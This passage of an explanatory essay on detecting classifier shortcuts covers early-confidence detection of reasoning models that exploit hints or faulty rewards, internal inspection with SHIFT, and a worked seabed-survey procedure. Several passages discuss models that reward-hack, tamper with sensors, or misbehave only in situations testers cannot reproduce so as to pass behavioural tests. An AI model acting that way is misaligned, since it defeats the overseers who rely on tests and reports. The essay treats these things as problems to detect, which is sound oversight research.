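Language models that write out their reasoning can reveal a shortcut in another way. If a model gets its answer from a hint, it may be sure of the answer before it has done any of the reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, call this premature answer commitment and measure it as follows:

1. Stop the model after each step of its reasoning and make it answer at once.
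2. Take its probability p(w) for every token w that could begin the answer. Its confidence is minus the entropy of these probabilities, Σ_w p(w) ln p(w), which is zero when the model is certain.
3. Plot confidence against progress through the reasoning and measure the area under the curve. A high value means that the model settled on an answer early.

Suppose a model choosing between two answers gives its favourite a probability of 50% after each of the first two steps, 90% after the third and 97% after the fourth. Its confidence at those steps is −0.69, −0.69, −0.33 and −0.13, an average of −0.46. A model that starts at 97% and stays there averages −0.13. Calculating these averages doesn't require knowing which answer is right.

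The researchers created three kinds of shortcut. In the first, the prompt included the correct answer and said that a Stanford professor believed it. In the second, they trained models on data with a hidden hint, such as a maths problem whose question number was its answer. In the third, training also rewarded wrong answers with a certain property, such as being divisible by 5. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed only with the hint or the faulty reward in place.

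The table compares the method with TRACE, an earlier method that samples eight answers at each stage. The scores measure how well each method separated shortcuts from honest reasoning, averaged over three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task and shortcut | Early confidence | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, stated hint | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Maths, hidden hint | 0.89 | 0.92 |
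| Maths, faulty reward | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Code, stated hint | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Code, hidden hint | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Code, faulty reward | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The new method is about as accurate as TRACE on maths, somewhat more accurate on code, and roughly 15 times faster. Both did much better than having GPT-4o, an older language model, read the reasoning for signs of cheating. Asking the models whether their answers would pass was misleading in some tests. It scored 0.28 on maths with a stated hint, because the models reported less confidence when they took the shortcut.

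A model can also become confident early because a question is easy, and Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging maths problems. They set the alarm threshold using examples they already knew to be shortcuts or genuine reasoning. A team without such examples could still check its model's answers in order, starting with those where the model became confident earliest. This would not reveal which cue the model used, and the method can't help with a network like the sponge classifier, which writes no reasoning.

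### What inspection requires

Comparing a model's answers requires only being able to ask it questions. SHIFT requires access to the model's activations and a way to change them, so a team can't use it on a model that a company offers only through a website. The team also has to train or find an autoencoder for the model. Measuring early confidence requires less than SHIFT, but the team must be able to interrupt the model's reasoning and read its probabilities.

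SHIFT also needs a person who can recognise a wrong feature. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) explains why a better description of the model can't replace that person. A perfect explanation shows what the model calculates, and perfect accuracy shows that its answers match the outcomes. Neither shows whether the model uses the feature responsible for those outcomes.

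People can often recognise a wrong feature easily when the features are gender and profession, but they may be unable to when the task is beyond human ability. Marks expects SHIFT to fail at distinguishing a classifier that detects true statements from one that detects what smart people believe. A person who can't tell which statements are true probably couldn't tell the two features apart. He is more hopeful about models that might tamper with sensors, because a suspicious model's answer would depend on features that represent the cameras, and people can recognise those features.

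Sometimes a model may contain no feature that distinguishes the right reason for a prediction from the wrong one. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with a test for prime numbers. Fermat's test picks a random number a below n and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. The calculation for 561 can end exactly like the one for the prime 563, and no step in it records whether the number has factors. A model might likewise predict good sensor readings from both real success and tampering, without representing the difference between them. Better tests for primes exist, so this is only an analogy, and the post reports no clear case where telling two mechanisms apart is infeasible. But it gives only about a 20% chance that a theorem could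 rule out such cases for sensor tampering.

### Whether internal evidence needs behaviour to back it

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from internals alone will rarely persuade people to take expensive action, such as withdrawing an AI system. Suppose a method indicates that a model predicts terrible consequences from its action, but nobody can see how the action would cause them. Decision-makers would probably hesitate even if theory and experiments supported the method well. The evidence has to lead to some behaviour that people can see is wrong.

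The doubts about autoencoders support this view. SHIFT's result is persuasive largely because the balanced biographies showed that the classifier relied on gender. But in the hard version of the problem, requiring bad behaviour before acting would miss a model that misbehaves only in situations its testers can't reproduce, since that model would pass every behavioural test.

Redwood Research accepts that internal evidence can help find an input on which the model misbehaves, or support one interpretation of behaviour already observed. It can also justify less demanding precautions. If the sponge team found a rock feature among the main drivers of the network's answers, that would be reason enough to spend a day replacing rock with sand in the old photographs. If the answers then changed, the team would have evidence that the biologist could check without understanding autoencoders.

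## A complete procedure, worked through for a seabed survey

The sponge team lacks labels for the new site but has labelled photographs from earlier ones. It can treat each earlier site as new, see which methods would have given the right warning there, and choose a procedure before the ship leaves port. How well this prepares the team depends on how much real surveys differ.

### What changes between surveys

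Two surveys can photograph the same kind of seabed very differently. *Improved Benthic Classification using Resolution Scaling and SymmNet Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Doig, Pizarro and Williams, 2023) attributes this to differences in the camera, its height above the bottom, the lighting and the water. At a site about 800 metres deep in the eastern Pacific, one robot submarine took photographs from 6 metres up, with each pixel covering 6 mm of seabed. Another took them from 2 metres up, at 0.8 mm per pixel. A classifier trained on the coarser images classified 64% of the finer ones correctly, and one trained on the finer images classified 55% of the coarser ones correctly. Bringing both sets to the same scale raised each figure to about 74%.

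Doig and colleagues then used the unlabelled photographs to make the network's features more similar across the two surveys, which raised the figures to 94% and 83%. This is a form of domain-adversarial training, which made Rosenfeld and Garg's accuracy limit less reliable. A team that adapts its network this way should therefore test its alarms on the adapted version.

In *Why Domain Matters*, Wille, Miller and colleagues (2026) measured eight properties of underwater photographs: visibility, brightness, colour cast, crowding, the size of the animals, the background, and the camera's tilt and viewing angle. They tested a detector of four kinds of seabed animal on photographs at the extremes of each property. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.94 in clear water and 0.84 in murky water. The background made a larger difference, with scores of 0.90 on complex ground and 0.74 on plain ground.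 An animal on bare sand ought to be easier to see, so the detector may have learned to use rocky surroundings as a cue. But photographs of plain ground may also be harder for other reasons, such as having few animals in them.

The mix of species changes too, and a team can correct for this if nothing else has changed. Beijbom, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Quantification in-the-wild*, tried such corrections on two surveys. For plankton, where mainly the mix changed, the best correction reduced the error in the estimated proportions to 4.7%. For Caribbean coral reefs, where the same categories also looked different from place to place, the corrections did worse than simply counting the classifier's answers.

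### How much accuracy classifiers lose at new sites

Many published scores do not measure this loss. For example, *Leveraging existing sparse point annotations for benthic imagery dense segmentation* (2026) divides its 391 seabed images into training and test sets at random, so photographs from one site can end up in both. On land, *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviewed 201 studies of automatic wildlife cameras and found that only 62% tested a model beyond its training data. The measured losses ranged from 6 to nearly 70 points.

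Several recent underwater studies did hold back whole places for testing. *GHiML* (Xu, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2026) classified the type of ground in seafloor photographs. *ReefNet* (Felemban, Battach and colleagues, 2025) identified corals, using a Red Sea lagoon as the new place. *Comparative Assessment of Deep Learning Architectures for Underwater Subsurface Kelp Forest Segmentation* (Balasubramanian, Borja and colleagues, 2026) outlined kelp, and *Spectral-YOLOv13* assessed the health of corals. All the scores in the table run from 0 to 100, but each study used its own measure.

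| Study and task | Comparison score | Score at the new place |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, type of ground | 77.9 | 64.8 |
| Felemban and colleagues, corals, DINOv2 network | 79.3 | 65.8 |
| Felemban and colleagues, corals, ViT-B/16 network | 79.8 | 54.8 |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues, kelp | 78.2 | 71.2 |
| *Spectral-YOLOv13*, coral health | 53.8 | 48.2 |

The two coral networks were half a point apart on familiar sources and 11 points apart in the Red Sea, so the reference score was a poor guide to which would do better there. Felemban and colleagues warn that their two columns average over different sets of corals, so the size of each fall is uncertain. In the coral health study, the score fell only to 52.1 when the model had trained on the reef and the test photographs came from a later date, a smaller fall than in a new place.

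The kelp study also contains a real case of shared error. In one photograph from Woody Island in Nova Scotia, kelp covered 27.8% of the picture, but three networks estimated between 9.8% and 15.4%. In one from New Hampshire, kelp covered 82.3%, and the same networks estimated between 76.6% and 81.7%. The three estimates were about equally close together in both photographs, but they were nearly right only in the one from New Hampshire.

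Accuracy can vary widely even within one region. In *How many labels do you need?*, Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi (2026) trained fish-detection models on 19 Australian reef sites and tested them on a twentieth, holding back each site in turn. The best model's score averaged 0.70 out of 1. It ranged from 0.23 to 1.00, excluding one site where every photograph contained fish. Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi attribute this spread mainly to unequal numbers of photographs with and without fish.

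They also argue that older networks fail at new sites because they learn what each site looks like. Photographs grouped by site in a plot of one such network's features, but by whether they showed fish in a plot of an adapted DINOv2 network's features. But the two networks scored almost the same at held-out sites, 0.63 and 0.64, so plotting a network's features can't replace testing it.

### What labels cost

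According to Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi, an expert labels about 50 to 100 images an hour, so a survey of 100,000 images would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Beijbom and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 person-years to label one set of Caribbean reef photographs. *Reducing Label Dependency for Underwater Scene Understanding* (Raine, Maire and colleagues, 2024) explains that untrained people hired online can't replace the experts, because telling the species apart takes expertise. Even expert labels contain mistakes. Raine, Marchant and colleagues (2023, *Image Labels Are All You Need for Coarse Seagrass Segmentation*) rechecked 13,378 labelled patches of seabed and corrected 591 of them.

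But a few labels from the new site can help a lot. In Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi's tests, 10 labelled images per species gave an average accuracy of 73%, and 20 gave 79%. A team that can get labels should do that first. The procedure below is for a team that can't, or that can get only a handful.

### Step 1: list the cues that could mislead

The list of cues can start with the properties Wille and colleagues measured, plus anything the biologist knows to accompany sponges. For each cue, the team counts the labelled photographs in four groups: sponge and cue, sponge only, cue only, and neither. If the sponge-only and cue-only groups are both empty, as they are for rock, the old labels can't show whether the network relies on the cue.

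The biologist then notes whether each cue should keep its relation to the label at the new site, and why. This depends on what the label means. *Deep blueprint* (Game, Piechaud and Howell, 2026) classifies biotopes, which are habitats together with their typical species, and the type of ground is part of the definition. Relying on rock would be partly right for that label. The paper also warns that experts may have used information missing from the photograph, such as its surroundings, and a network might replace this with whatever cue it can find.

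### Step 2: rehearse on past sites

Suppose the team has 12 labelled sites. It trains the network on 11 of them, runs every detector on the twelfth without using its labels, and then compares the results with those labels. It repeats this until each site has been left out. Sites photographed on the same cruise with the same camera should be left out together, because otherwise the test is easier than the real task.

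For each site, the team records how far the accuracy estimate exceeded the true accuracy and how often the best rival model disagreed with the network. Suppose the largest overestimate was 6 percentage points and the highest disagreement rate was 24%. These figures include the effects of ordinary differences in light and water, which random batches of reference photographs would miss.

The past errors also say something about the next one. If the new site is no different in kind from the old ones, any of the 13 errors is equally likely to be the largest. The probability that the new error exceeds every past one is therefore

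1 / (12 + 1) = 1/13, or about 8%.

With an estimate of 88%, the team could expect an accuracy of at least 82%, with a 1 in 13 risk that it would be lower. Reducing that risk to 5% would take 19 past sites, and reducing it to 1% would take 99. The calculation is approximate because the team trained each rehearsal network on 11 sites and the deployed network on 12.

"No different in kind" here means that, before anyone sees the results, every ordering of the 13 sites is equally probable. Statisticians call this exchangeability. The sponge site violates it, because 40% of its photographs are mixed cases and no past site had any. If the outline marks the sponge, the error at the new site is 88 − 58 = 30 points, five times the largest past error. More sites of the old kind wouldn't help, because with 1,000 of them the formula would give a risk of 1 in 1,001 and the error would still be 30 points.

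The team often has reason to doubt exchangeability in advance, perhaps because it chose the new site for being deeper than any earlier one. It can also train a classifier for each of the 13 sites to tell that site's photographs from those of the other 12. If the new site is by far the easiest to distinguish, the team shouldn't rely on the 1-in-13 figure.

### Step 3: plant a known cue

The team can't use rehearsal to test whether a detector would catch reliance on rock, because rock was a reliable cue at every past site. But it can create a similar problem on purpose. It adds a small coloured mark to every sponge photograph from 11 sites, then trains a copy of the network on all the photographs from those sites. For 40% of the photographs from the twelfth site, it reverses the marking, leaving the mark off sponges and adding it to bare seabed.

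The table assumes that the network relies only on the mark and always reads it correctly, and that a rival ignores the mark and is right on 90% of photographs.

| | Mark always matches the label | Mark conflicts in 40% of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 100% | 60% |
| Confidence estimate | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement with a second network that relies on the mark | 100% | 100% |
| Disagreement with the rival | 10% | 42% |
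| Answers that change when the mark is added or removed | 100% | 100% |

In this case, the confidence estimate and the agreement rate don't detect any of the fall in accuracy. The rival detects it, and editing the mark reveals the reliance before accuracy falls. Real networks will give less tidy results, so the team should first confirm that its network learned the mark, then vary how often the mark conflicts. It should also try a harmless change, such as a green tint on all the new photographs, to see which detectors raise false alarms. Ideally, one person plants the cue and another runs the detectors without knowing what it is.

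A detector that catches reliance on a coloured mark may still miss reliance on rock, which is harder to edit out of a picture cleanly. A better test would also include a planted cue that covers much of the picture, such as a texture on the ground.

### Step 4: fix thresholds and responses before deployment

Without a written plan, a team that has paid for a cruise will be tempted to explain an alarm away. The team therefore writes down its limits in advance, setting them at the lowest past accuracy estimate and the highest past disagreement rate. At a site of the old kind, each limit has about a 1-in-13 chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one is at most 2/13, or 15%. Because a single alarm may be false, the team should first respond with something cheap, such as a day of the biologist's time, before paying for anything as expensive as another cruise.

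| Accuracy estimate | Disagreement with rivals | What to suspect | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | No new problem, or a cue that every rival shares | Report the estimate with the rehearsed errors, and check a few photographs if anyone can |
| Low | Normal | Silt, blur, poor light or a camera fault | Correct or rescale the images and run the tests again |
| Normal | High | A cue that no longer matches the label, or a harmless difference that the rival exploited | Withhold the contradicted answers, show those photographs to a biologist and edit the listed cues |
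| Low | High | A site unlike the earlier ones | Withhold all answers until some labels are available |

### Step 5: run the detectors together

At the sponge site, the confidence estimate is 88%, which is normal. Two networks trained in the same way agree as often as before, so their agreement rate gives no sign of lost accuracy. However, the search finds a rival network that disagrees with the deployed one on 43.6% of the photographs, well above the past maximum of 24%. These results match the third row of the table.

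The biologist looks at the contradicted photographs and finds many sponge-like shapes on sand. The team then swaps rock for sand and sand for rock, which changes 82% of the network's answers. Swapping rock for different rock, and sand for different sand, changes only 18%, because the network sometimes misidentifies the ground. The network therefore relies on the ground, which the team could have learned from its old photographs before deployment. Only the new photographs show that ground and outline now often indicate different answers.

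Normal values for the confidence estimate and agreement rate are no reason to doubt this conclusion, since both measures also missed the planted cue. But the team can't conclude that accuracy is 58%, because it doesn't know which of the two seabeds it has photographed. At this stage, the team should report that the network relies on the ground, that its accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, and that the 88% figure should not be used.

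The team can still use some of the answers. Both models are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the photographs where the cues agree. On mixed cases, they give the same answer only when exactly one of them misjudges its cue, and that answer is right half the time, or on 9% of mixed cases. The accuracy on photographs where the models agree is therefore

(0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.09) / 0.564 = 92.6%,

where 0.564 is the share on which they agree. The result is the same on both seabeds. Out of 1,000 photographs, the team could release 564 answers, of which about 42 would be wrong, and withhold 436. This assumes that when rock and outline agree, they still indicate the right answer, and that the models' misjudgments remain independent.

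However, the released photographs are not a fair sample of the site. If the shapes are sponges, the released photographs leave out most of the sponges on sand. The team therefore shouldn't use these photographs to estimate how common sponges are or where they live.

### Step 6: seek partial truth

The team may be able to learn something about a few of the photographs even if nobody can label them all. Side-scan sonar, which builds an image from echoes of sound, could help show where rock lies under silt. Sonar has its own problems with new sites, although the model in *BenthicDINO* (2026) did better on shipwrecks recorded by unfamiliar sonar equipment than models trained on those recordings. Sonar would probably show what the ground is, but not whether the shape on it is a sponge.

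A later visit may settle that, because a heap of sediment is more likely than a sponge to shift or disappear. *Long-Term Visual Localization in Dynamic Benthic Environments* (2026) describes a programme that sends a robot submarine back to fixed sites. The programme photographed one site, a reef with corals, sponges and sand about 40 metres down, in 2010, 2012 and 2014. The submarine has to return close enough to the same spot to find the same shape again.

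Physical samples give the clearest answer. *BenthicNet*, which describes a worldwide collection of seafloor images, notes that grabs, cores and preserved specimens are less efficient to collect and store than photographs. But the team needs only a few samples if it collects them at the sites shown in the photographs on which the models disagree.

Suppose it samples 20 of these at random, and the outline-based model is right on 17 and the deployed network on 3. The deployed network's estimated accuracy at the site is then

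0.564 × 92.6% + 0.436 × 15% = 59%.

With 20 samples, the 95% confidence interval for the share the deployed network gets right is 3% to 38%. Its overall accuracy would then be between 54% and 69%, which rules out the estimate of 88%. The team should replace the network with the outline-based model at this site, or retrain it on photographs with the ground swapped.

The team has to sample at random from the disagreements. A grab that works in sand may fail on bare rock, and samples taken only from sand would provide no evidence about encrusting sponges. If the team can't sample one of the two groups, it should report the accuracy on that group as unknown.

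### The methods compared

| Method | Assumes | Needs | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence estimate | Confidence falls when accuracy does | The model and reference data | Blur, noise and poor light | Confident errors from a wrong feature |
| Importance weighting | Only the mix of familiar inputs has changed | Reference data covering every kind of new input | A known change in the mix | Inputs of a new kind |
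| Optimal transport | The cases are the same but their recorded features differ | A suitable measure of distance | A known recording fault | A real change in the cases |
| Agreement between models | Agreement and accuracy change together | Several models | Many ordinary shifts | Errors that the models share |
| Search for a rival | Some rival can use the right feature | Unlabelled data and a way to train or sample rivals | Inputs whose answers the old labels leave open | Features that no rival can use |
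| Training models on different features | Mixed cases are common enough | Unlabelled mixed cases | Cues that nobody suspected | Which model is right |
| Editing a cue | The edit changes the cue and preserves the label | A suspected cue and an audit of the edits | Reliance on that cue | Cues that nobody listed |
| Consistency checks | True answers obey a known relation | Related inputs | Answers that contradict each other | Errors that stay the same |
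| Eliciting a model's knowledge | Truth stands out inside the model | Access to activations or probabilities | Right answers that the model does not give | Another feature that stands out more |
| Inspecting internals | A person can recognise the features | Activations and a way to separate them | An unsuspected cue, even without mixed cases | Features that are missing, merged or misnamed |

### Tasks beyond human judgement

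Much of this procedure depends on past labelled sites, and tasks that people have never been able to judge have no equivalent. A mathematician may label hundreds of short proofs but none that are too long for anyone to follow. A team checking proofs could treat levels of difficulty as sites, training on easier proofs and testing on the next level up, but the levels are not exchangeable because the task it cares about is always harder than the hardest labelled one. If the accuracy estimate was too high by 1, 2, 4 and 7 points at four successive levels, the team should expect it to be too high by more than 7 at the next. If the levels were exchangeable, the probability of that would be only 1 in 5.

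Listing cues and fixing responses in advance carry over to the hard task unchanged. Planting a cue also carries over, because the team knows where it put the cue and can see whether the answers follow it without knowing which answers are right. The search for rivals needs no labels on the hard task either, although the team would have to set its alarm threshold using easier tasks. Edits carry over when the team can be sure that they don't change the unknown answer, as with renaming the variables in a proof or deleting a professor's opinion from the question.

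Whether a team can check some of its models' answers depends on the task. It can compare a forecast with the eventual outcome, and a computer can check a formal proof. When no such check exists, the team can still withhold the answers on which its models disagree. But unlike the sponge team, it can't calculate how accurate the remaining answers are, because it has no evidence that the models are usually right when they agree.
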